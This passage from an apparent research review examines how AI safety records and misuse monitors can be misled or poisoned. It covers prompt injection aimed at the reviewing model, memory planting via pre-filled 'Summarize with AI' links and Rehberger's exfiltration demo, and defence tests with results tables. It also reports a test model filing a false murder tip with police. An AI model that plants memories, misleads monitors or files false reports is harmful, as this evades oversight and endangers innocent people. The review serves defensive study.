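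A monitor that groups accounts adds another risk, because strangers' requests can affect how it treats a user. During two months of hostile testing, Brown and colleagues found that ambiguous examples stayed in a group's memory too long and caused many false positives. They responded by removing duplicates and showing the reviewing model only the most suspicious examples. They don't report how many false positives came from grouping before or after the change.

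The reviewing model is instructed to treat similar evidence from several sessions as much stronger than repetition within one. This makes sense if one attacker controls all the accounts, as in a Sybil attack. But thirty students who get the same exercise in a computer-security course will also send similar requests from thirty accounts, and that similarity is not evidence of an attack. The harmless traffic in the experiment came mainly from programming and web tasks, so the published false-positive rates probably understate the rate for security students and professionals. The instructions include a warning that the policy can block legitimate defensive work and cause harm through false positives.

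Someone could also try to exploit the grouping by sending suspicious requests that resemble a particular person's. The studies didn't test this, and it looks difficult because the attacker would need to know what the victim usually asks, and the reviewing model would still read the victim's own request before refusing it. In Brown and colleagues' design, only that request would be refused. If a company instead used the group's score to restrict accounts, the evidence against the victim would be mostly other people's conversations, which the company could hardly show them.

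### Text that misleads the model reading the log

Prompt injection can also target the model that reads the logs. For example, a guilty user might add false reassurance. In Brown and colleagues' hostile testing, people with full access to the monitor's workings tried to mislead the reviewing model with material such as fake approvals. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions (82%), which is a good result against well-informed attackers, but it missed the other 116.

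CSTM-Bench includes a similar trick, in which the attacker uses a later session to tell the monitor that the earlier ones were an authorised exercise. Azarafrooz counts it as a missed detection if the monitor drops its alarm in response, because the monitor can't check the claim. The benchmark doesn't score these cases separately, so how often the trick works is unknown. The scoring rule is sensible, but a genuine security tester would need some way to prove their permission outside the chat.

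Text from a third party might also make an innocent user look guilty. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence. It tested monitors on records of agents that had come across a malicious instruction in an email or another tool's output. In some records the agent obeyed, and in others it refused and finished the user's task. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation could barely tell these apart (AUROC 0.52), while those that judged the agent's actions reached 0.99.

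The content monitors failed because the malicious text appears in the log whether or not the agent acts on it. It seems to follow that a user could get a suspicious log just by asking an agent to read an email that contains such text. This is an inference, since Pramod and colleagues measured whether monitors recognise harmful behaviour by agents, not whom a company would blame for it.

Judging actions would protect that user, but it would not protect a user whose agent obeyed the email. In that case the action itself is harmful, and a record that omits the email would make it look as if the user had requested it.

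## Incidents involving deployed assistants

Laboratory tests show what an attacker could do to an assistant's memory, but not whether anyone tries. In real products, dozens of companies have tried to plant memories in people's assistants, though their aim was free advertising.

### Promotional memories

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages and in emails. Each button opened the reader's own assistant with a request already typed in, which combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In links from 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. One of the companies was a security vendor.

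According to Microsoft, every case involved a real business, not hackers or scammers. The researchers traced the practice to free, ready-made tools that marketers promote as a way to get AI to cite websites more often. Most of the requests were only for trust, but the most aggressive were attempts to save whole passages of sales copy.

The survey counts attempts, so it can't show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the memory, or whether anyone received worse advice as a result. Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported tricks no longer worked on Copilot, its own assistant. The serious harms it describes, such as a small firm losing its reserves on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. But the true number of attempts could be much higher than 50, because Microsoft counted each wording once and looked only at links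 in email, while many such buttons presumably appear only on websites.

Some of the attempts probably worked. In the experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, product promotions were the planted memories that models used most often.

The buttons also obscure where a request came from. A poisoned document reaches the assistant as a document, but a pre-filled request arrives in the box where the user normally types. Unless the software records that a link supplied the text, the assistant has little reason to doubt that the user wrote it. A safety record that also left out the source would attribute a stranger's words to the user.

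Even so, the survey provides very little evidence about attempts to make someone look dangerous. A company can profit from a website button that adds a favourable memory to thousands of assistants. But a false safety note is useful only to someone with a grudge against a particular person, and they have no reason to put such a button on a website.

### Rehberger's discovery in 2024

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text in a document, an image or a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories. In one demonstration, ChatGPT recorded that the user was 102 years old and believed the Earth was flat. Rehberger reported this to OpenAI in May, and the company closed the report, treating the problem as a safety issue rather than a security vulnerability.

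Rehberger then demonstrated that a planted memory could make the ChatGPT app for Mac computers send the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to a server he controlled, and keep doing so in later conversations. In September 2024, OpenAI released a fix that blocked this route for stealing data, but untrusted text could still plant memories.

OpenAI has since given users more ways to inspect what ChatGPT remembers. These make false memories easier to find but don't prevent them, as Pulipaka and colleagues showed in 2026 tests on the live website.

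OpenAI's first response would be a poor way to handle a false safety note, which can harm someone without leaking any data. The response is understandable if the worst result of a false memory is a silly answer.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, a ChatGPT user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned one of the shooter's accounts about eight months earlier but had not told the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's account in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

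According to the letter, an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and human reviewers then examined it. They found that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI closed the account, but they did not identify "credible and imminent planning", which was then the threshold for referring a case to the police.

OpenAI also has a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but it missed a second account that the shooter had used. OpenAI discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary does not say when the shooter opened the account or what they wrote there, so it is unclear whether they opened it to evade the ban or already had it before they were banned.

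Either way, this is the clearest public example of a safety record that applied only to an account when it should have applied to the person. Nobody had to alter or delete the record of the ban, which was presumably accurate. It had no effect on the other account because OpenAI did not know that both belonged to the same person. Friedman and Resnick's model of cheap pseudonyms predicts this problem wherever people can easily get another name.

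Better links between accounts might not have prevented the shooting. If OpenAI had found the second account in 2025, it would probably have closed that one too, and the shooter could have gone to another company's chatbot. The decision not to contact the police probably mattered more, although nobody can know what the police would have done with a referral.

Sources disagree about how much the reviewers should have seen. In *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Wilkins (2026) writes that the shooter relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the attack and that OpenAI staff knew about the chats beforehand. O'Leary maintains that the reviewers saw no planning that met the threshold. The letter doesn't quote the conversations, so readers can't judge from it whether the reviewers' decision was reasonable.

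O’Leary promised several changes:

- OpenAI would work with the Canadian government and outside experts to strengthen its referral criteria.
- It would set up direct contacts with Canadian police.
- It would get better at detecting people who return after a ban, giving priority to the most dangerous.
- It would periodically reassess the thresholds that its automated systems use to detect possible violence.
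- ChatGPT would direct more users in distress to help in their own country or region.

OpenAI had already loosened its referral criteria several months before the letter. O'Leary writes that under the newer criteria, the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. This suggests that OpenAI did not review its old bans when the criteria changed. Stored records can't prevent anything unless someone rereads them, but reviewing every old ban under looser criteria would also produce many more mistaken referrals.

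### Pressure to refer more people

After a case like Tumbler Ridge, a company has strong reasons to report more of its users. Failing to report a user becomes international news if someone dies, but the public may never hear about a harmless person hurt by a report.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, described this pressure when he commented on a later Anthropic case, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. He had some sympathy for the company because AI firms face significant liability if they stay silent and a crime follows. But he also thought growing public hostility would push them to "over-disclose", knowing that some of the people they report shouldn't be targets.

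In the invented example from earlier, reviewers upheld about 8 of 9 true flags and 10 of about 1,000 accidental ones. Suppose a public tragedy makes them more cautious, so they uphold all 9 true flags but also 3% of the accidental ones. They catch one more dangerous person and wrongly uphold about 20 more cases. The share of upheld cases that are correct falls by about half, to 23%.

That could still be a good trade. One prevented massacre would easily justify 20 short, polite visits from a police officer. The trade is much harder to justify if the visits involve armed units or arrests, and an AI company has little control over how the police respond. Looser criteria also make planted evidence more effective, because the person planting it doesn't have to invent as much.

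OpenAI's count of more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 may partly reflect the looser criteria, but this cannot be confirmed without a figure from before the change.

### Claude conversations that reached the police

In the second half of 2026, news outlets reported three cases in which Anthropic told the authorities about threats that people had typed to Claude. Two of the threats were against Anthropic.

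*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises a case that began in San Francisco in August, as reported by the San Francisco Standard, a local news site that obtained the police report. On a Friday afternoon, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. Anthropic contacted the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told the Standard that he had been joking. As of September 4, police had not arrested him and he faced no charges.

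Anthropic had reason to take the threat seriously. According to the same reporting, days after the messages, security guards stopped a man in the company's lobby who said an executive would be killed. A spokesperson told the Standard that the referral showed the company's safeguards were working as intended.

According to The American Prospect, an American political magazine, Anthropic refused to show police the messages, citing its internal policy. Common Dreams, which dates the call to the previous year, reports that the user said he had Amodei "in his sights", whereas Anthropic told police that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic". The user may have written more than the press has quoted, but without the messages, police couldn't check whether Anthropic had described them fairly. Withholding them protected the user's privacy, but this was of limited benefit to him once Anthropic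 had accused him of planning to kill its staff.

*‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Florida case, drawing on an arrest report and local news. On September 26, a woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she allegedly wrote that she had a new gun. Investigators wrote that Anthropic's monitoring looks for key phrases and threatening content, and that these statements went to human reviewers because they were so severe. The reviewers reported the statements, and deputies arrested the woman at her home.

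Court records list a felony charge against the woman, filed on September 30, under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. The court scheduled her to answer the charge at an arraignment on November 2. According to the sheriff, she said she uses AI like a "diary". If the sheriff's account is accurate, she probably wrote the messages, but her remark doesn't show that she intended to attack anyone. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counted this as at least the third such conversation to reach police since August.

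Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) describes the third Anthropic case. On November 24, a man in his 40s in Namyangju, a city near Seoul, threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters because he was unhappy with Claude's answers. Anthropic sent his messages and user information to the FBI, which alerted the South Korean police. On December 2, officers went to his home while a special operations unit stood by. They found no explosives, and he told them that he had been swearing at the AI as a joke.

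Reports differ on whether the case is over. Police told the news agency AFP that they had closed it, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). But Radar Digital, citing The Korea Herald, reports that the authorities were still considering criminal liability. Lin and Yang (2026), in *惊动FBI！韩国男子对AI扬言“炸Anthropic总部”，韩警方上门排查*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, add a possible reason. Police were studying whether the law covers the man's threats, which also included sending explosives by freight, because he made them to a chatbot and not on a public forum.

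### Threats that were real as text

The San Francisco and South Korean cases both look like unusual false positives, because the users had, by their own accounts, typed violent threats. A test that compared the flags from Anthropic's systems with the conversations would count both as correct. Any mistake was in inferring from the threats that the users were dangerous. A safety summary that recorded "threatened to bomb a company's headquarters" would be factual about the South Korean man but would give a poor idea of how dangerous he was.

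These cases also do not show how often Anthropic is wrong. The press learned about them because a newspaper obtained a police report, deputies made an arrest or a special unit responded. Referrals that ended with a quiet phone call would attract much less attention, as would cases where the police found real danger and kept the investigation secret.

Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do without explaining who decides, how quickly, or how serious a threat has to be. He doesn't argue that Anthropic should have stayed silent. The privacy policy that Constantin cites permits disclosure when Anthropic believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property, but users can't tell from it when the company will report someone.

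Anthropic was also both the reviewer and the intended victim in two of the three cases, which is awkward because people who feel threatened may well judge an ambiguous message more harshly. Common Dreams reports on an Anthropic job advertisement, found by The American Prospect, for an intelligence specialist to track threats including terrorism, crime and "activism". Critics call this a "pre-crime" approach. The advertisement is not evidence that Anthropic uses Claude conversations for this work, but if the company did, a user's politics could affect how reviewers interpret an angry joke.

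### Shared and stolen accounts

In all three Anthropic cases, the account's owner apparently wrote the messages, so none is an example of someone getting another person into trouble. The cases still show how a company and the police would handle one.

In Florida, the reported evidence is two messages sent less than a day apart. In South Korea, police identified the user by IP address, which corresponds to an internet connection that a family, an office or everyone in a café may share. If a flatmate had typed the threat on the man's laptop, police would have gone to the same home and probably asked for him.

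An innocent owner in that position would have to convince the police that somebody else had typed the messages. Guilty users can say this too, so a denial is weak evidence by itself. Login records might help if a thief had used a stolen password, because the messages would probably come from an unfamiliar device or place. They would be much less useful if a flatmate had borrowed the owner's laptop, because the messages would come from the usual device and address.

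Companies' published statistics don't separate these cases either. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about 1 for every 270 accounts it closed in that period. Some of the reversals may have involved accounts that a thief had misused, but Anthropic gives no reasons for them. Without the number of appeals, the ratio also can't show how many bans were mistaken, since many people whose accounts were wrongly closed probably open another instead of appealing.

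### The missing case

People have worried about planted threats since companies began disclosing that they might report users. When OpenAI described its referrals in 2025, Futurism asked how the company would guard against swatters (people who make false emergency reports) who impersonated someone else while making violent threats to a chatbot.

None of the incidents above involves a safety record that somebody planted to harm another person. If anyone has documented such a case, it has attracted little attention. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the victim, the company and the police would all have trouble recognising it. The victim may notice only a refusal or a closed account. The company would find the threat in its own logs, and the victim's denial would resemble those of guilty users. The police might visit, find nothing and close the case, treating the threat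 as a bad joke. The person who typed the threat has reason to keep quiet, whereas a security researcher wants credit for a discovery.

WFTV, a television station in Orlando, reported on a Florida woman who spent 24 hours in jail over evidence that, investigators later determined, someone may have fabricated with AI. Deputies had earlier arrested her for domestic battery after a former boyfriend accused her of attacking him. No AI company had flagged her, so the case is not evidence about safety records, but it suggests that false digital evidence can put somebody in jail before anyone examines it properly.

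Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports the other case, which involved no human malice. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder case while the company was testing it. The model filled in an online form without a name or contact details and wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description in the area". Anthropic judged that this and similar incidents had minimal real-world impact, and it turned off live internet access for its internal tests. The tip apparently didn't name anyone, but the incident shows that an assistant with web access can file a false report without any user asking it to accuse someone. If police received such a report about a real person, they might have trouble tracing it.

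A simpler reason for the missing case may be that planting threats in an assistant is a slow and unreliable way to send police to somebody's home. A false emergency call can bring officers within minutes, but a planted threat brings them only if the company upholds the flag on review and decides to refer it to the police. In San Francisco, Anthropic called the police more than three days after the messages, and in South Korea officers arrived after eight days.

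## Swatting, false reports and mass reporting

*Swatting* means making a false emergency report to get armed police sent to someone's address. It is named after the special weapons and tactics (SWAT) teams of American police forces. Emergency services have dealt with swatting for years, as child-welfare agencies and online platforms have with false complaints. They therefore have evidence that nobody yet has for AI safety records, including convictions, official counts and a measured rate of deliberate lies.

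### The death of Andrew Finch

On December 28, 2017, police surrounded a house in Wichita, Kansas, because a caller had falsely reported that a man inside had killed his father and was holding relatives hostage. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the man who stepped onto the porch was Andrew Finch, who lived there and had no idea why the police had come. Officers told him to put up his hands. When he unexpectedly dropped them, an officer shot and killed him.

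According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Sentenced In Deadly Wichita Swatting Case*, the call started with a quarrel between two players of the video game Call of Duty. Casey Viner, in Ohio, asked Tyler Barriss, in Los Angeles, to swat Shane Gaskill, in Wichita. Gaskill noticed Barriss stalking him online and dared him to go ahead, but gave him his old address. Finch had no connection with any of them.

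In 2019, a federal court sentenced Barriss to 20 years in prison, which prosecutors believed was the longest sentence imposed for such a hoax. Viner, who had tried to erase his messages to Barriss, got 15 months, according to Krebs on Security's *Man Who Hired Deadly Swatting Gets 15 Months* (2019). Gaskill received a deferred prosecution, and the officer who fired the shot faced no charges.

Barriss was wrong about who lived in the house, but the police still went to the address he gave them. A safety record attached to an account has a similar weakness. A schoolboy who types threats into a classmate's laptop may not know that the account belongs to the classmate's mother, and the threats would go on her record.

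Most swatting doesn't end in a death. Barriss also pleaded guilty to dozens of similar crimes in which nobody was injured. The Week (2024) reported that at least two innocent people had died because of swatting calls, one shot by officers and one of a heart attack, and that many more had suffered injuries or lasting psychological trauma.

### Grudges, money and an audience

Alan Filion, a teenager from Lancaster, California, made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between about August 2022 and January 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*. He advertised paid swatting services online, and prosecutors say he also did it for fun. His targets included schools, religious institutions, government officials and private individuals. In some cases, officers entered homes with their weapons drawn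 and detained the people inside. In February 2025, when Filion was 18, a court sentenced him to 48 months in prison for making interstate threats.

One of the four calls in Filion's guilty plea closely resembles a threat planted in someone's AI account, because both are false confessions in the victim's name. In July 2023, Filion called a police dispatch number in Texas and pretended to be a senior federal law enforcement officer. He gave the officer's home address, claimed to have killed the officer's mother and threatened to kill any police who responded. Filion had only a voice and an address to make his story believable, while an impostor using someone else's chatbot has the victim's own account.

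Other swatters don't care who their victims are. Between August 21 and 25, 2025, hoax callers reported gunmen at several American universities. The Center for Internet Security's *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports* concludes with high confidence that members of an online group called Purgatory made calls to at least 10 universities. Axios' *School shooter hoaxes will only get worse, experts say* (2025) reports that roughly a dozen colleges had issued false alerts. One alert interrupted a mass for new students at Villanova University in Pennsylvania (Tuquero, 2025, *Villanova University was targeted by 'swatting'*). Police cleared the campuses quickly, but nearly all the calls led to lockdowns and panic.

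On April 30, 2026, federal prosecutors announced charges against a juvenile who had claimed to belong to Purgatory. The defendant chose the institutions at random and had no affiliation with any of them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Charges Announced Against Member of Online Cybercriminal Group “Purgatory”*. Prosecutors say swatters often want to harass rivals or impress people in their online communities. One member had boasted online about the Villanova call. The head of a non-profit that studied the group said its members had talked about how successful it was, according to a syndicated story republished by the Miami Herald (2026).

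In an August 2026 notice, the FBI says callers have shifted from targeting private individuals, often people they dislike, to targeting schools, hospitals and other public buildings. However, private homes remain the most frequent targets, according to the Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026), which draws on a survey of American emergency call centres. Both could be true if attacks on institutions are growing from a lower level.

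People who swat for attention have little reason to plant a threat in a stranger's chatbot, because any result would come days later and they probably wouldn't see it. A former partner with a grudge, who doesn't need an audience, might still have a reason to. The older kind of swatting, between people who know each other, is therefore a better guide to whether planted flags will become common than the campus hoaxes are.

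### Official counts

The FBI doesn't publish an annual number of swatting calls. In May 2023 it began a national database, which had soon recorded 129 incidents, according to ABC News' *FBI creates a national database to track swatting*. By September 2023 the total had passed 300, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Kustoff. The FBI's 2026 notice gives no count.

The Public Safety Threat Alliance, which shares information about threats to emergency services, ran the survey with APCO International, an association of emergency communications staff, from December 2025 to January 2026. Of 766 respondents, 641 said they had handled at least one swatting incident in the previous year, 65 said they had handled none, and 60 had no way of tracking the number.

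The published bands allow a rough minimum. Among those affected, 473 reported one to five incidents, 100 reported six to ten, and 68 reported more than ten. If every respondent had the lowest number in their band, the total would be

473 × 1 + 100 × 6 + 68 × 11 = 1,821

The true number could be much higher, since few centres will have been at the bottom of their band and many didn't take part. It could also be somewhat lower if several respondents counted the same incident. Call centres that had experienced swatting were probably keener to answer, so the survey can't show what share of all centres it affects. The FBI's figure of 300 covers only incidents that police chose to report over about five months, so the difference between it and 1,821 doesn't show that swatting has increased sixfold.

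None of these figures shows how likely a particular report is to be false, because that would also require a count of the genuine reports of gunmen and hostages. The number of incidents doesn't show how many offenders there were either. Filion alone made more calls in 17 months than the FBI's database recorded from everyone in its first summer, although the database may have included some of his.

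### Laws and police responses

American prosecutors have charged swatters under several different laws. Barriss pleaded guilty in the Kansas case to cyberstalking, conspiracy and making a false report that resulted in a death. Filion pleaded guilty to making interstate threats. Some states have passed laws against false emergency reports. In 2022, Kentucky approved a bill that increased the penalties and let courts order offenders to compensate the people and agencies affected. David Kustoff, a congressman from Tennessee, has introduced a federal bill on fake emergency calls.

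Longer prison sentences will deter only people who expect to be caught, and the Justice Department says that swatters often don't. It is also unclear how well laws on false emergency reports would cover someone who types a threat into another person's chatbot account, because the AI company, rather than the impostor, contacts the police and believes its report is true.

Police and their partners have also tried to recognise hoaxes earlier. During the August 2025 campaign, analysts at the Center for Internet Security saw some of the calls as they happened and warned law enforcement. Their warnings helped an entertainment company avoid evacuating its venues. Police in Michigan recognised several calls as false on the night of one of the campus hoaxes, according to the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism's *GPAHE uncovers group claiming to be behind string of university swatting calls*.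 But many of the call centres in the 2026 survey had no written procedure for swatting, and few had specific training.

The FBI advises people to look for corroboration, since a real emergency in a public place usually prompts calls from several witnesses. A private conversation with an assistant normally has no other witness, so a company that wants corroboration has to look for it in login records or the user's other behaviour.

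### What is known about AI-generated voices

There is solid evidence that swatters use artificial voices, but it is much less clear how often AI generates them. In 2023, Vice examined 35 recordings that a paid swatter known as Torswats had posted online. The voice appeared to be synthetic in all but two. Police in Dubuque, Iowa, confirmed that a caller had used an "automated or synthesized voice" to threaten a local high school. Vice couldn't establish whether the caller had used an AI tool or an older kind of speech program.

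The 2026 survey counted 262 instances of AI-generated voices, which staff identified from signs such as a robotic tone, a flat rhythm or odd phrasing. The true number could be higher or lower, because staff who relied on these signs would miss a convincing AI voice and might wrongly count a nervous teenager reading from a script.

Artificial voices help callers hide who they are and may make it easier to place many calls. But a hoax can succeed without them, and the Justice Department's announcements about Barriss, Filion and the Purgatory defendant don't mention them. They matter even less when an impostor plants threats in a text chat, which requires no voice.

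### Coordinated complaints in Vietnam

*Mass reporting* means making coordinated complaints to get a person's account or content removed. In December 2021, Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it had removed a Vietnamese network for doing this to activists and other critics of the government. The network submitted hundreds of complaints, and in some cases thousands, falsely accusing its targets of various violations, according to *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021).

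Meta had already acted against mass reporting in Vietnam that July, when it removed E47, a Facebook group that mobilised its members to report posts they disliked. The December network was separate, according to Pearson in *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists*, so removing E47 evidently hadn't ended the practice. The Vietnamese government said the accounts in the December case belonged to "anti-state" elements, which Radio Free Asia calls false in *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government*.

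Gleicher does not say how many activists lost their accounts, so the case is good evidence that people attempt mass reporting on a large scale, but not that it works. The case also shows a limit of defences against Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many. The Vietnamese network relied mainly on authentic accounts and duplicates, so a platform that merged each person's duplicate accounts into one would still have received false complaints from many real people using genuine accounts. Platforms can penalise people who file abusive complaints, but they first have to identify those complaints.

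Colten Meisner's *The Weaponization of Platform Governance* (2023) treats mass reporting as a form of harassment against people who earn money from what they post. A temporary suspension can cost them income, so the complainants may succeed even if the platform eventually rejects every complaint.

An AI company would have the same problem with mass reporting only if it acted on complaints about its users. A thousand complaints could then persuade a reviewer to open the victim's account and read ordinary conversations with suspicion. A novelist's or a security researcher's conversations might look alarming to a reviewer who reads them that way.

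### How many false reports are deliberate

Treating every unproven report as a lie overestimates malice. In *False Allegations of Abuse and Neglect When Parents Separate*, Nico Trocmé and Nicholas Bala (2005) analysed 7,672 investigations by Canadian child-welfare services from the last three months of 1998. Investigators didn't substantiate the suspected abuse or neglect in more than a third of these cases, but they considered only 4% of all the reports to be intentionally false.

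Those figures imply that at most about one unsubstantiated report in eight was a deliberate lie. The rest included honest mistakes and suspicions that might have been right but lacked evidence. For example, a teacher who reports a bruise that turns out to come from football has done what teachers are supposed to do.

The rate of intentionally false reports tripled to 12% where parents were in a dispute over custody or access to the child, though investigators still judged most reports in these cases to be honest. Anonymous reporters and parents without custody made intentionally false reports most often, while parents with custody and the children themselves made them least often.

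The 4% estimate covers reports that investigators judged to be lies. They might have missed some lies, either by believing the report or by taking it for an honest mistake, and they might have mistaken some honest people for liars. The data are old, and child-welfare reports differ from AI flags in many ways, so the 4% can't be assumed to apply to flags. The data are more useful for showing that the rate depends heavily on the relationship between the reporter and the person reported. If planted flags follow the same pattern, they will be concentrated among people going through a divorce, a bad breakup or a feud at home, who often know each other's passwords.

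The same distinction would help with "red flag" laws, under which American courts can temporarily take guns away from someone who appears dangerous. The police can file a petition, and in some states relatives and others can too. No one seems to have measured a comparable rate of deliberately false petitions. Courts record how many petitions they deny, but a judge may deny an honest one because the evidence is too weak.

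In at least one well-documented abuse, a Colorado woman petitioned in 2020 for an order against a police officer who had shot and killed her son. To qualify as a family member, she falsely swore that she and the officer had a child together. The judge rejected the petition and prosecutors charged her with perjury. The lie was fairly easy to expose because she had to sign her name to the claim and defend it in court, which someone who types a threat into another person's account doesn't have to do.

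### A record that outlasted exoneration

A record can do lasting harm even when nobody has lied. In August 2022, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported that a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals in 2021 because a nurse wanted photos before a video appointment. The photos were automatically copied to his Google account, where the company's systems flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. Google closed the account, and the police opened an investigation. The father lost access to his email, contacts and phone number.

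The police examined his data and concluded that he had committed no crime. He asked the investigator to tell Google that he was innocent, but the investigator told him he would have to talk to Google himself. He sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore the account. Hill found another father, in Houston, with a similar story.

The system had correctly detected an image of a naked child, but Google did not consider the nurse's request that explained it. A safety summary can go wrong in the same way if it records what a user uploaded but not why.

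A company may reasonably ban people who have broken its rules without committing a crime, so Google could argue that it didn't have to follow the police's conclusion. That argument is much weaker when the police have established an innocent explanation for the images that led to the ban. The victim of a planted threat could likewise convince a detective that somebody else had typed it and still have a violent threat on their record with the AI company.

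### How far the comparison with AI assistants holds

Swatting works partly because ignoring a true report is dangerous, and this is the reason that applies most closely to AI companies. According to the Public Safety Threat Alliance, emergency staff have to treat every report as real until they have definite proof of a hoax. AI companies aren't under quite the same obligation, but after Tumbler Ridge they know people will criticize them if they dismiss concerns about a user who then kills someone. In both systems, people who make false reports benefit from the reasonable fear of ignoring a real threat.

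The urgency of a swatting call applies only partly to AI companies. A dispatcher may have seconds to decide, whereas Anthropic contacted the police more than three days after the threats in the San Francisco case. A company with days to decide can check whether the messages came from a familiar device and read months of earlier conversation. But the urgency may return if the company makes a referral. In the South Korean case, a special operations unit stood by while officers visited the man's home.

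The report also becomes more credible when it passes through the company. A dispatcher may well doubt an anonymous swatting call, but a referral comes to the police from a well-known company whose trained staff have reviewed the evidence. If an impostor wrote the messages, the referral makes the threat seem to come from a far more trustworthy source than it did. This can happen even if every reviewer is careful and honest.

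Swatters can stay anonymous and call from almost anywhere in the world, and Filion threatened places across the United States from California. A planted chat appears to come from the account's owner, and its real author usually needed access to that account. This limits how many people one impostor can target, since someone who had to borrow each target's laptop could not keep up a rate of five a week for a year and a half. It also gives an innocent owner a short list of suspects. Stolen passwords weaken both protections, and poisoned documents could too, if false content from them reached safety records.

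The biggest difference is that an assistant's evidence usually comes from the user's own account. A man's messages telling a chatbot that he is planning a shooting are closer to a confession than a neighbour's report of the same plan would be. The account's owner usually wrote the messages, so planted threats probably make up a smaller share of AI flags than deliberate lies do of third-party complaints. But the rare victim of an impostor is worse off, because reviewers have good reason to trust messages from the user's own account.

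Lies about an emergency are also easier to disprove than planted threats. At the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, it took about an hour to establish that there was no gunman, because police could search the campus. No similar search can expose a planted threat. Officers who find no weapons in someone's home learn that the person probably can't carry out an attack that day, but they still don't know who typed the messages.

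## Tests of technical defences

Several defences start when the assistant first receives a piece of text, because that is when evidence about who wrote it is easiest to collect. Others act later, when the system stores, reads or acts on a note. Researchers have tried these defences on personal memory and on agents' memory, but there seem to be no published trials on safety records. Most of the attackers in the trials didn't know about the defence, so a company would probably get worse results against a determined attacker.

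### Telling the writer what to ignore

The simplest protection at the writing stage is to tell the model not to save anything because a document asks it to. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions of this:

- Plain hardening adds the rule to the assistant's standing instructions.
- Optimised hardening uses a program that keeps rewriting the rule until it works against evasive attacks.
- Marking wraps each outside document in tags that label it as untrusted, and adds a strict reminder not to form memories from it.
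- The combined version uses plain hardening and marking together.

They ran their original attack against each defence. They then adapted the attack by repeating their search for effective wording, this time with access to the defended instructions. The table gives the percentage of false behaviour memories that each assistant stored, with the original attack first and the adapted attack second.

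| Model | Plain hardening | Optimised hardening | Marking | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

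The same defence could work almost perfectly on one model and fail on another. Even plain hardening protected Gemini completely, although Gemini had stored 88.6% of the false memories without a defence. Optimised hardening cut the rate to 0% on Claude under both the original and the adapted attack. On Kimi, the rate was 6.2% under the original attack but 64.6% under the adapted one, so a company that tested only the original attack would have thought Kimi fairly safe.

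The adapted attack sometimes did worse than the original, for example against marking on DeepSeek. The search for better wording evidently failed there, and a more skilful attacker might still succeed.

Plain and optimised hardening didn't stop the models from saving what users directly asked them to save. That is good for ordinary users, but it means these defences also don't stop a model from saving a false statement that a flatmate types. The assistants in these trials managed their own memory, so the results may not apply to a separate model that writes safety summaries.

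### Looking for planted text

A company can also examine a document before the assistant reads it. Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model scan documents and remove passages written to plant a memory. Their best scanner scored above 0.96 at locating these passages.

They also trained *activation probes*, small classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes while it processes a document. The probes usually scored above 0.95 AUROC, which means they ranked a poisoned document above a harmless one in more than 95% of random pairs.

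An AUROC of 0.95 is less impressive when nearly all documents are harmless. If the scores for harmless and poisoned documents follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with that AUROC that wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents will catch only about half of the poisoned ones.

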